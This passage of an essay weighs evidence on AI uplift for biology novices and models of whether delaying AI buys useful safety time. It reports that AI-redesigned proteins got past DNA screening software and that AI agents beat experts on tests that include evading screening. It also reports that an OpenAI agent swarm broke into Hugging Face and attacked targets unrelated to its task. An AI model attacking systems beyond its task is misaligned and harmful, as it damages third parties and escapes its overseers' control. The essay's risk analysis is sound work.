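The best evidence on hands-on skill comes from a randomised trial that the research group Active Site ran between June and August 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The 153 participants had almost no laboratory experience. They had 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks modelled on parts of virus research, and nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to use. One group had only the internet, and the other also had leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. Earlier laboratory studies of this kind had at most ten participants or were short.

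Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27 percent would complete them with AI and 12 percent without.

The trial had too few successes for a precise comparison. Its results are compatible with AI making success anywhere from about a quarter as likely to 2.6 times as likely. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial like this would have failed to detect the effect about 64 percent of the time.

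Other measures gave more sign of a benefit. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked and finished one core task about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also combined the evidence from all the tasks and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

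Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. That fits the tacit-knowledge objection, since a video can show how an expert's hands move.

Lack of practical skill doesn't explain all the failures, though. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reexamined the AI group's chats and notebooks for one of the core tasks. Part of that task needed no manual skill, since participants only had to choose the right materials from a list and decide how to use them. The original analysis counted 56 people as choosing correctly, but many of them had requested several materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had made choices that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded. The success rate at the hands-on stage may therefore have been as high as 41 percent, about twice the 21 percent implied by the original count.

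If better advice had led all 60 people who requested materials to the right choices, and 41 percent of them had then succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose badly may also have been less skilled at lab work. But Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and that they handle badly written questions better.

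AI helps novices much more when all the work is on a computer. In the study described in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), 10 people without a scientific background answered biology questions and 47 people with a scientific background did programming tasks. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. According to the blog post *Novice Uplift?*, accuracy rose from about 5 to 17 percent, so most answers were still wrong.

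| Study | Participants | Task | Result with AI, compared with internet only | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues | 12 teams of three | Planning | 0.22 points lower out of 9 | p = 0.64 |
| OpenAI | 50 biologists, 50 students | Answering questions | 0.88 and 0.25 points higher out of 10 | Neither significant |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Laboratory work | 5.2% finished, against 6.6% | Risk ratio 0.24 to 2.62 |
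| *LLM Novice Uplift* | 57 novices | Computer tasks | 4.2 times as accurate | 2.6 to 6.9 times |

### Is the barrier falling?

These studies don't form a trend, because they tested different people on different tasks with different models. Only one was a large laboratory trial. Four new leading models came out while it was running, and the models it tested are now more than a year old. There is too little data to be sure that the practical barrier is falling, or to say how fast.

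The trial does show that lack of laboratory skill was a real barrier for novices in mid-2025. After eight weeks of work in a fully equipped laboratory, only nine of the 153 had finished the core tasks. This counts against the claim that people can easily pick up what they need, although an estimate of weeks to months for the basic skills allows for slow learners. Real attackers would also have to find a laboratory and materials and combine the separate steps, none of which the trial required, but they could take longer than eight weeks.

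The part of the barrier that came from bad advice is probably shrinking fastest. AI has tended to improve quickly wherever success is easy to check, and developers can check whether a model chose the right materials more easily than whether a novice carried out the procedure correctly.

People with some training are a bigger worry, since they can spot bad advice and already have the basic skills. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that AI can help experts in neighbouring fields fill gaps in their knowledge, while experts in the field itself mostly gain speed, breadth and help with problems. In a planning test that Anthropic reported in 2026, also only on paper, biologists with PhDs scored 0.64 out of 1 on average with AI and 0.37 without it, although the judges considered none of the plans fully workable. METR wants researchers to start piloting trials of how much AI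 helps experts, but warns that experts are harder to recruit and success at new research is harder to define. It is therefore plausible that the barrier holds for novices but not for trained people, though nobody has tested this properly in a laboratory.

AI itself still lacks some of the judgement of experienced biologists. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave five AI agents the records from 20 points in real projects where a laboratory had to decide what to do next. The best agent met 41 percent of the marking criteria, which were based on what the laboratory had actually decided. A one-sentence hint often showed that the agents had the relevant knowledge but had failed to use it, which suggests that developers could fix this weakness fairly soon.

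A user without manual skill could also work around the obstacle by having machines do the work. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, describes a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn written requests into experiments and run the equipment. People still had to build the laboratory, prepare supplies, deal with some breakdowns and interpret some of the results. The study of the laboratory doesn't show that a novice could use it for dangerous work. But if such laboratories spread, an attacker's lack of manual skill may matter less than whether the operators check what their customers ask for.

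### What people have done with the time

The safeguards that AI companies added in 2025 keep the skill barrier up for longer by withholding help. They protect the public only until a novice can get equally good help from a freely available model, unless the developers of such models find a way to leave out the dangerous knowledge. Once developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, they can't take them back, and other people can retrain the model to stop refusing.

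Screening of DNA orders doesn't depend on the customer being unskilled. Many DNA manufacturers check whether an order resembles something dangerous and whether the customer has a good reason to want it. An industry group has done this voluntarily since 2009. In 2024 the White House told researchers with federal funding to buy only from companies that screen. In May 2025 a new administration ordered those rules replaced within 90 days but missed the deadline.

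AI can also weaken the screening. In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that AI-redesigned versions of dangerous proteins could get past the software that companies used. The team had worked with the software's makers to fix most of the problem before publishing, but the improved software still missed about 3 percent of the designs most likely to work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that AI agents now beat the median expert on tests that include evading screening. Companies will have to keep improving their screening because adversaries adapt to it.

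If AI removed the skill barrier, protection would also depend much more on screening. Suppose that 6 percent of the people who try to do harm have enough skill, and that screening stops 90 percent of them. Then 0.6 percent get past both barriers. If AI gave everyone the skill, 10 percent would get past, and screening would have to stop 99.4 percent of attempts to give the same protection as before. These numbers are illustrative, and skilled people are probably better than others at evading screening. But a safeguard may seem adequate today only because most people who would test it lack the skill to get that far.

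Detecting outbreaks early would help no matter who caused them or how much skill they had. Health agencies expanded sewage monitoring during the Covid pandemic, and the United States tests samples from some arriving air travellers. Neither prevents an attack, and an early warning is useful only if governments can respond quickly with tests, protective equipment, drugs and vaccines. In October 2026 Britain announced a laboratory that will use AI to strengthen the country's resilience to biological threats. According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), it has up to £300 million in government funding and company commitments. Investments like this would still be useful if laboratory skill stopped being a barrier, and they help against natural outbreaks in any case.

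Governments need other methods against states, because states can train their own specialists. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) reports on an analysis that recommends nine layers of defence and concludes that cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker, but that governments mostly have to deter state programmes. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley recommends stronger export controls and on-site inspections under the treaty that bans biological weapons. She notes that the mere threat of an inspection has led secret programmes to stop work temporarily, move equipment or destroy documents. Better AI advice might help a programme recover faster, but it wouldn't prevent inspections.

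She also warns against regulating new technology based on worst cases, because this can hold back useful medical research. Her warning supports measuring what people can actually do with AI, but it doesn't justify waiting for proof before building any safeguards. The Active Site trial took four people working full-time for over a year, and recent classifiers probably took teams of engineers months to develop. METR therefore recommends that companies have tested safeguards ready before a trial finds a serious effect. Starting early also gives developers time to find out which legitimate scientific questions their classifiers wrongly block.

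## When does a delay make AI safer?

Even if chatbots will one day make up for a lack of laboratory skill, a delay is valuable because it gives companies and governments time to build defences. More generally, a delay makes AI safer if something that affects the danger changes before the AI arrives. If nothing would change, line 5 of the only-delays argument is right, and a later date calls for the same decisions as an earlier one. Several people have modelled the value of extra time, and depending on the assumptions, a delay can remove most of the risk or make it slightly worse.

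### Finishing in time

Suppose powerful AI will arrive in eight years, and the safety research needed to handle it could take anywhere from 0 to 40 years, with every length equally likely. The chance that the research finishes in time is 8/40, or 20 percent. A two-year delay raises it to 10/40, or 25 percent.

Delaying AI from eight years away to ten helps only if the safety research takes between eight and ten years. If it takes six, researchers would have been ready anyway, and if it takes thirty, they still won't be. So the expected benefit of the delay is the chance that the research finishes during it, multiplied by how much safer the finished research makes AI. Someone who is sure that safety research is nearly done, or that it is hopeless, can consistently say that two years make no difference, but most people aren't sure of either.

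The blog post *The benefit of intervening sooner* gives a more general formula. Let F(t) be the chance that AI has caused a disaster by year t if nobody prevents it, and let f(t) be the probability density for a safety plan taking t years. Starting the plan in year s₁ instead of the later year s₂ lowers the chance of disaster by

∫ f(t) × [F(t + s₂) − F(t + s₁)] dt.

A plan that takes t years finishes in year t + s₁ if it starts in year s₁, or t + s₂ if it starts in year s₂, so the earlier start helps only if the disaster would have struck between those two finish dates. The formula weights the chance of this by the probability of each t and adds up the results. It also covers delays, because pushing AI back by two years has the same effect as starting the plan two years sooner. The benefit is roughly the number of years gained times the yearly chance of disaster around the time the plan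 would finish. The post estimates this benefit at a third to a half of a percentage point for each year gained.

The formula assumes that disaster is certain without the plan and that the plan works once it is finished, so the benefit is smaller if either assumption is uncertain. The post's main example is a very slow plan. People develop a way to make humans more intelligent, then wait at least twenty years, and then the more intelligent people solve alignment in ten stages that average two years each. If the chance of disaster is 5 percent each year, starting in five years instead of ten lowers the chance of disaster by 2.3 percentage points. The benefit is small because the plan takes forty years on average and would probably finish too late anyway. Its chance of finishing before disaster is about 8 percent with the later start and 10 percent with the earlier one.

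### Work that more people can't speed up

The value of extra time also depends on whether the work comes in stages. The table compares three kinds of safety work that each take twenty years on average.

| Safety work | Chance of being ready if AI comes in 8 years, then 10 | If AI comes in 18 years, then 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Any length from 0 to 40 years, equally likely | 20%, then 25% | 45%, then 50% |
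| One breakthrough with a constant chance each year | 33%, then 39% | 59%, then 63% |
| Ten stages in order, averaging two years each | 1%, then 3% | 41%, then 54% |

For work done in stages, a two-year delay raises the chance of being ready by 2 percentage points if AI would otherwise come in eight years, and by 13 points if it would come in eighteen. A single short delay may therefore look useless even when several together would make a large difference. Six two-year delays, which move AI's arrival from 8 years away to 20, raise the chance of being ready from 1 to 54 percent, far more than six times the gain from the first delay.

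Money can sometimes replace time, but only for work that people can share. Suppose a safety programme needs four years of experiments that must be done in sequence, followed by 60 person-years of work that can be shared. Ten people would need ten years, sixty would need five, and six hundred would still need slightly more than four. If AI is three years away, no amount of hiring will be enough, but with a two-year delay sixty people could finish.

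AIs doing research might also shorten the experiments, since they can work day and night and many times faster than people. But they can't shorten a step that consists of waiting, such as watching for faults that take years to appear, as the leukaemia did in the gene therapy trials. This supports Carlsmith's view that time will still matter when AI does much of the research.

### Is a late year worth more than an early one?

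Safety researchers can learn only a limited amount about a dangerous AI system before anyone has built something like it. Suppose the most important work takes three years with a nearly finished system, but the developer would normally launch after one year. Delaying the launch by two years would give researchers enough time, but postponing the whole project by a decade wouldn't help with that work, because they would still have only one year with the system.

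Slowing down now can leave less time later. While developers hold back, chips improve and ideas accumulate, so progress may be faster when they resume. Suppose a one-year slowdown today shortens the final, most useful period by six months. The slowdown gains nothing if late years are worth twice as much as early ones, and does considerable harm if they are worth ten times as much.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) expects a "safety windfall" once developers have a system that is ready to become AGI, because they could then test and modify the actual system and use it to speed up their research. The easy improvements would eventually run out. In one of his scenarios, safety work reduces the risk at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first 3.6 months, 25 percent a year for the next year, 5 percent a year for the next five years, and 2 percent a year after that. A risk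 of 20 percent would then fall to about 14 percent after 3.6 months and 10 percent after 1.3 years, but it would take another five years to reach 8 percent. He calculates that the best pause in this scenario is 1.3 years.

If developers can also choose how quickly they reach AGI, the best plan in Bostrom's model is often to get there faster and then pause before launch, which he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one scenario, AGI would normally take another five years and the risk today is 20 percent. The best plan is then to build AGI at once, if possible, pause for 1.3 years, and launch 3.7 years ahead of schedule.

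That plan relies heavily on the pause. If competition or impatience prevented it, developers would launch at a 20 percent risk. On the normal schedule, five years of ordinary safety work would have lowered the risk to about 15 percent before any pause. Someone who doubts that a late pause will happen therefore has a reason to want an early delay, even if each early year helps less. Bostrom's rates of progress are also assumptions, since nobody has yet studied a finished AGI.

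### Gan's model, step by step

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Gan models the same trade-off for a laboratory in the final stage of AI development. This stage begins when AI fully automates software engineering and ends when AI surpasses top human experts at virtually every intellectual task. The laboratory divides its computing power, which doubles every six months, among serving customers, improving its models and doing safety research.

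Gan distinguishes two dangers. State hazard is the danger of operating a model of a given capability, and it builds up while the model is in use. Step hazard is the danger of advancing to a stronger model, whose behaviour nobody knows yet. It depends on how far capability rises, not how long that takes. Spreading the same progress over more months therefore adds state hazard but leaves step hazard unchanged. If nothing else changed, slowing down would make a catastrophe (permanent loss of control of AI) more likely.

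A slowdown can still help because it gives the laboratory time to build up safety knowledge. Gan treats this as a stock, S, that protects against the dangers of all later models. The hazard rate at any moment is

(h + k × v) × exp(−S),

where h is the state hazard, k is the step hazard for each unit of progress, and v is the speed of progress. Adding 0.69 to S halves the danger. Research adds to the stock at a rate that depends on how much computing power it gets and on how productive it is. Nobody knows that productivity. More computing power also brings diminishing returns. Moving all of it into safety research multiplies the usual safety share by 20 but makes learning only 2.7 times as fast.

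A month's pause reduces total hazard by the protection gained that month times all the hazard still ahead, minus the hazard during the pause itself. In Gan's scenario, development at full speed takes 18 months and has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, or a cumulative hazard of 1.386. A month of safety research at the usual level adds 0.086 to protection (S), and a month's pause at the start adds only 0.002 of hazard. That pause therefore reduces total hazard by 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or 0.117. By month 16, a pause would increase total hazard, because the current model is already dangerous and there is little later hazard left to prevent.

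The next table shows what different delays of about a year do to the 75 percent chance of catastrophe.

| Kind of delay | What safety research achieves | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Pause at the start, with computing power moved from AI progress to safety research | As much as Gan's scenario assumes | 15% |
| The same pause | Half of the knowledge stops applying as AI advances | 31% |
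| Pause at the start | Nothing | 70% |
| Less computing power for AI progress throughout | Nothing | 80% |
| Using older models to do the AI research | Nothing | 92% |

Delays of the same length can thus help a great deal or do harm. The pause in the third row (70 percent) helps even though the research achieves nothing, because computing power keeps growing during the pause and the laboratory later spends less time with its most dangerous models. This benefit could disappear or reverse if rushing makes each step more dangerous, which Gan's formula leaves out.

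### How much the scenario proves

In Gan's main policy, the laboratory spends a year on safety research alone and then follows the full-speed path a year late. Computing power has quadrupled by then, so the path takes one-eighth of it instead of half, and the laboratory puts the rest into safety. This lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent at full speed to 2 percent, or to 8 percent if safety research is only 69 percent as productive as the scenario assumes.

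Customers would get no services for the first 30 months, and over five years they would lose 13 percent of the services they would otherwise get. The five-year loss is this small only because computing power and AI quality grow so fast in the scenario that most of the value comes near the end. A real company might go bankrupt before then. If the regulator could be confident that safety research was as productive as in the scenario, a version with seven and a half months of safety research would reduce five-year services by only 4.1 percent and leave a risk of 8 percent.

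These inputs are judgments, mostly from the AI Futures Project. Gan takes from that group both the 75 percent risk and the view that a regime of outside safety checks would cut it to about 40 percent. He treats the regime as a year's pause and sets the productivity of safety research so that the model gives 40 percent. The model therefore shows what follows if a year of research helps that much, but it can't be evidence that it does. Other forecasters start from much lower risks, and Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent.

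A government may be unable to promise both a low hazard and a short delay. Suppose it wants to keep the hazard below about 1.6 percent a month for each of three companies, while delaying AI by no more than a year. Without safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard alone would be 57 times too high, so researchers would have to halve it almost six times. If all computing power went to safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, and all of them about 17. The government has 30 months, the normal 18 plus the extra 12. But if research is half as productive, the halvings would take 34 months, and no plan could meet both goals. Nobody has measured how productive this research would be, so we don't know whether a one-year delay is enough.

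### What waiting costs

People face other dangers while they wait for AI, and a safe superintelligence might protect them. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighs those dangers against the danger of launching too early. Suppose launching AI today has a chance r of destroying humanity, safety work shrinks r at a rate g per year, and something else destroys humanity at a rate m per year. Waiting a little longer gains g × r, the reduction in the danger of launching. It loses m × (1 − r), the chance that humanity dies while waiting when the launch would have gone well. Waiting is therefore worthwhile until r falls to

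m/(m + g).

If safety work reduces the danger, r, by a tenth each year and the other risks come to 0.1 percent a year, people should launch when r falls to about 1 percent. If r starts at 20 percent, that would take thirty years.

Bostrom reaches a different answer because he also counts ordinary deaths. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could find cures for their diseases and reverse ageing. He compares launching it to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die. In his model, people alive today live an average of 40 more years without superintelligence and 1,400 with it. He treats the 40 years as a constant 2.5 percent yearly chance of death. Using that figure in the formula instead of the risk of extinction raises the stopping point from about 1 percent to about 19 percent. With an initial risk of 20 percent and safety progress of 10 percent a year,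 the best wait drops from thirty years to eight months.

The best waits in his basic model, from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, vary enormously with the assumptions.

| Yearly reduction in risk | Initial risk of 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
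| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The recommended wait is short when safety work is very slow, because waiting reduces the risk very little, and when it is very fast, because the risk soon becomes small. The wait is longest when the pace is in between. Even an analysis that gives heavy weight to deaths during the delay often recommends some delay, so it doesn't support ignoring an obstacle just because the obstacle is temporary.

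The constant death rate makes waiting look more harmful than it is. People have 40 years left on average, so a constant rate means 2.5 percent of them die each year. But most of their deaths will come towards the end of that time, and the current rate is only about 0.8 percent a year, or 170,000 deaths a day. Using the actual rate, and letting it rise as today's population ages, lengthens the best wait from eight months to about ten years. The choice of death rate matters much less when safety work is fast, because the best wait is then short either way.

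Bostrom calculates that superintelligence would raise life expectancy even with a 97 percent chance of killing everyone, because a 3 percent chance of living 1,400 years averages slightly more than 40 years. This compares launching immediately with never launching, so it doesn't show whether waiting would be better. It also treats a small chance of a very long life as equal to a normal life, which few people would accept. His later models account for this aversion to risk, which generally makes the best wait somewhat longer.

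In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) objects that Bostrom counts only people alive now. Bostrom acknowledges this and leaves future generations for later work. If future people count, extinction is far worse than the deaths of everyone alive today, and a long delay that made it even slightly less likely could be worthwhile. Bostrom argued in 2003 that such delays could in theory be justified. The essay *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* opposes giving human extinction this special weight. The disagreement is about whose lives count, so a better estimate of the pace of safety research wouldn't settle it.

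Häggström also doubts that most people would accept a serious risk of everyone dying in exchange for a chance to live a thousand years. He thinks developers should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before they build superintelligence. Bostrom does recognise that people who are old, ill or miserable have more to gain from an early launch than people who are young and content, so any single best date favours some people over others.

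Other medical progress could also lower people's risk of dying during a delay. Bostrom gives an example in which people become confident that ageing will slow by 90 percent within five years, even without AGI. A fifty-year wait would then carry no more risk of death for them than a ten-year wait does now. His conclusion depends heavily on how likely such a breakthrough is, but he doesn't estimate its probability.

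In a more realistic version of the model, nobody knows the initial risk, and developers test the system as they improve it. The best policy is then to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. This policy helps only if developers are willing to delay the launch when a test fails.

Safety progress can also tempt people to launch too soon. Binder points out that a government worried about its own survival will accept more risk than is good for humanity. If it thinks it has a 1 percent chance each year of being destroyed in a war, by the formula it should launch once the danger falls to 9 percent, though humanity might do better if it waited for 1 percent. A new safety technique that cut the danger from 12 to 8 percent could then lead the government to launch when it would otherwise have kept waiting.

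### Is more time always better?

The world will also change in ways that have little to do with safety research. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares worlds where AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. In the later worlds, governments have had years to get used to weaker AI, and more people and money go into safety. Forethought notes that the effective altruism community, which includes many people working on AI risk, has grown by 10 to 25 percent a year. Eight more years at that pace would make it two to six times as large.

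Forethought also expects the final stage of progress to be slower if it starts later, which would give institutions more time to react. But a deliberate delay of the same length might not have that benefit. If AI takes until 2035 because each improvement is hard to find, the last improvements will probably be hard to find too. If a law instead stops research for eight years, the improvements will be as easy to find afterwards as they were before, and better chips may make them easier.

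A longer wait also leaves more time for an engineered pandemic, a war between great powers, or China to overtake the United States. Two Forethought researchers estimated how good the future would be depending on when AI research becomes fully automated, assuming AI doesn't take over. They rated the future 30 to 50 percent better if this happens by 2035 instead of 2027, mainly because a handful of people would be less likely to seize power. But they rated 2035 as 55 to 90 percent better than 2045, mainly because authoritarian governments would probably have more influence by then.

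The researchers call these numbers rough and say they might have ranked the dates differently on another day. They also expect AI takeover to be less likely if AI comes later, so someone worried mostly about takeover could still prefer 2045. Their estimates still show how the first eight years of a delay could be good and the next ten bad, so people who agree that more time is valuable still have to decide how much they want.

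### A later AI may be a different AI

Most of these models assume that safety researchers are studying the right kind of AI. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks most researchers aren't. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he predicts that LLMs will never become superintelligent and that somebody will eventually discover a different design, closer to the human brain. Like Chalmers, he considers the brain proof that such a design is possible, and he thinks it must be fairly simple because the human genome is small. People with that one design invented farming, science and computers, though evolution hadn't prepared them for any of these.

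Byrnes guesses that human-level AI of this kind would need only about as much computing power as one gaming graphics card, even for training. Making the design do anything clearly relevant to AGI would take a lot of work, but after that he expects superintelligence to need at most 30 more person-years of research. The change from a seemingly irrelevant design to superintelligence might take two years or almost no time. He thinks this will probably happen in 5 to 25 years.

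Most people who work on AI safety disagree with Byrnes, whose figures rest on his view of what the brain computes. In one well-known forecast, crossing the same gap takes millions of person-years of research. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies that could make so much money. For comparison, getting from the transformer to ChatGPT took five years and a great deal of computing power.

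Recent events also count against part of Byrnes's view. He expected LLMs to remain helpful tools, like search engines, and not to become autonomous researchers. He used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem that might have stayed unsolved even with billions of dollars in funding. Claude's large part in proving it shows that LLMs can contribute much more to research than he expected. But mathematics suits LLMs unusually well because a computer can check a proof, and Byrnes could still be right that LLMs can't start and run a billion-dollar company without human help.

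If Byrnes is right, the dangerous kind of AI will be very hard to delay. Limits on large data centres would slow the LLM companies but not researchers who test new ideas on small models and publish the results. Once the method for building the dangerous kind was public, tens of thousands of people or groups could use it. Byrnes wants AGI to come later, but he thinks campaigns against LLMs may help the researchers trying to replace LLMs, since those researchers can say they dislike LLMs too.

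The late pause that Bostrom recommends would also be nearly impossible. It requires time to study an almost finished system before launch, but Byrnes thinks a single training run might take the new design from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent. Developers could slow down on purpose only if one group had a big lead and kept its method secret, and he expects even that to gain months at best. Using the new AI to do safety research wouldn't solve the problem, because by the time it could help, it could much more easily invent superintelligence.

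A delay can change which kind of AI arrives first. By Alexander's rule, two more years bring an 18 percent chance of an advance as large as the transformer, though it might not be the kind that Byrnes expects. Suppose that LLMs have a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster if they become AGI first, and a new design has a 50 percent chance. If the new design has a 10 percent chance of arriving first, the overall risk is 23 percent. Now suppose that a two-year delay affects only LLMs, and that safety research cuts their risk to 16 percent in that time, but the chance that the new design arrives first doubles to 20 percent. The overall risk falls only to 22.8 percent, even though the research succeeded.

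The numbers are only an illustration, but others share Byrnes's worry. Forethought suggests that LLMs may be unusually safe because they learn to understand human values well from human writing. A system that learned by winning strategy games might be much harder to align. Gan models a similar problem, in which some safety knowledge stops applying as AI advances. When half of it stops applying, his plan of a year's research followed by the normal path requires safety research to be more productive than the scenario assumes. A new paradigm might make even more of that knowledge useless.

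Some preparation would still carry over to a new kind of AI system. DNA screening, outbreak detection and fixing security flaws in important software don't depend on how an AI system works. Methods that monitor a model's written reasoning would help only if the new system also reasoned in writing. Tests before release might be less reliable, because a system that keeps learning could fail at a dangerous task during the test and work out how to do it a month later.

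Byrnes studies the brain to prepare for AI that resembles it, and he thinks researchers need to work out how to align and test such systems while the design still looks unimportant. If these systems improve as quickly as he expects, there won't be time to do this once the design looks important. People who doubt that LLMs can become AGI have a particular reason to support this work now, since they expect AGI to come from a design that few safety researchers are studying.

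## Does a slowdown that people choose buy useful time?

People could also delay AI on purpose, and the usual objection is that somebody else will build it anyway. Yudkowsky made the best-known version of this objection in 2022. He argued that AI chips are everywhere and researchers keep improving and publishing algorithms, so about two years after the leading developer can destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. If all the powerful developers held back, weaker ones would get there later with less computing power. He concluded that holding back would only postpone the deadline for making AI safe, unless hardware and software progress both stopped completely worldwide.

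That is a forecast, so it covers only the prediction step of an argument that an obstacle only delays AI. A later deadline still gives people more time to make AI safe. Yudkowsky thinks humanity would be in great danger even with unlimited time, because developers may get only one try at aligning an AI that could kill everyone, but that objection applies to a delay of any length.

### How a limit wears out

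In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, published a draft treaty to control both hardware and software. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a ban on training any model with more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 had already taken. American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve any training run above 10²² calculations. Outside monitored buildings, nobody could keep more computing power in one place than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take two years at full speed to perform 10²⁴ calculations.

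A fixed limit of this kind gets weaker every year. Better algorithms and data have reduced the computing needed to reach a given level of ability about threefold a year, so the strongest model that developers could legally train would keep improving. If the limit starts M times below the amount of computing that produces dangerous AI, it lasts

log M / log 3

years. A limit ten times below the danger level lasts about two years, and one a hundred times below lasts about four. Nobody knows where the danger level is, so nobody knows M either.

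A sudden advance could use up much of that time at once. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone reduced the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress. If a similar advance came just after the treaty took effect, a limit ten times below the danger level would last less than four months.

The next table shows how long a fixed limit would last if algorithms improved more slowly.

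| Yearly reduction in the computing needed | Limit 10 times below the danger level | Limit 100 times below |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold, as now | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 1.5-fold | 5.7 years | 11 years |
| 1.1-fold | 24 years | 48 years |

Making the limit ten times stricter adds only two years at the current pace, but slowing research on algorithms can add decades. The draft treaty therefore restricts research too, though Scher and colleagues say they are not excited about this. Larger training runs could use only methods from an approved list. They think governments could enforce the research restrictions because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do such research, and inspectors could interview them. But a small group could test some ideas on 16 chips, and the treaty would fail if a new paradigm needed far less computing, like the one Byrnes expects.

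The other remedy is to keep lowering the limit. Cutting it threefold each year would bring it from 10²⁴ to about 10²² in four years. Developers originally didn't need permission to train at that level. The head of the treaty's technical body could lower the limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both agreed to keep it. The two governments would therefore have to keep outlawing training that had been legal a year earlier. If algorithms improved for long enough, ordinary home computers would become dangerous, and Scher and colleagues think it would be wrong to monitor those.

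But the limit doesn't have to last forever. Governments could lift it after, for example, years of successful alignment research. Scher and colleagues say a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, and they want governments to prepare for one lasting decades.

A government could also break the treaty openly and might then build superintelligence quickly, because the treaty leaves existing chips in use. If countries instead destroyed their AI chips and the means of making them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. *AI breakout time* points out that AI models already help build their successors, so going from 80 to 100 percent of the way to dangerous AI should be quicker than going from 60 to 80. The later countries stop, the less time they would have to react to a violation. This favours stopping early, whereas Bostrom's argument for studying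 a nearly finished system favours stopping late.

### How much time depends on who stops

If the leading developer stops and nobody else does, the delay is roughly its lead over the next one.

| Who stops | Time until somebody else catches up |
|---|---|
| One leading company | Weeks to a few months |
| All American companies | About six months |
| The United States and China | Perhaps two years |
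| Every country | As long as the limits hold |

The middle two rows come from Scher and colleagues. The first row reflects Amodei's remark that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which Lotz (2026) quotes in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, the forum writer CA23 (2026) expects Anthropic to lead by less than a month when it matters.

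Six months might be enough to test a new model thoroughly or secure a company's computers, but it is hardly enough to found a research field. A slowdown by the leading company would gain more time if the companies behind it depended on copying its work, since they would then have less to copy.

### What companies did in 2026

No government has adopted anything like the treaty, but the first real slowdowns came in 2026. In August, OpenAI paused some of its AI training for two weeks, its first pause for safety reasons. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company had judged an unreleased model, Astra, to be a "Critical" cybersecurity risk, and that its policy required a pause at that level. Earlier, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

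That break-in was one of two reasons Amodei gave in September for slowing down. The agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task, and he feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. His other reason was that AI had begun to speed up its own development. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on limits to the pace of progress, and that governments then try to reach an agreement with authoritarian countries. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access without waiting for its competitors.

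In his November essay, Amodei proposed a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model is allowed to help develop its successors. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. It also delayed its next model's pretraining, the first large stage of training, by at least six weeks. According to Lotz, the main aims were to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, and no security incident had prompted the delay.

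### How six weeks became three days

The AI Futures Project estimates that this six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although Lifland thinks the project's model slightly understates the effect. The effect is small because Anthropic delayed a training run but did not stop its research. Its researchers can keep improving their methods with the models they already have and use the improvements when the run begins. They lose only six weeks of help from a somewhat better model.

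That loss can be small. If the new model would make research 6 percent faster, going without it for 42 days loses 6 percent of 42 days' work, or about two and a half days. The AI Futures Project's model is more complicated, but the loss is much shorter than the delay whenever the old model is nearly as useful as the new one.

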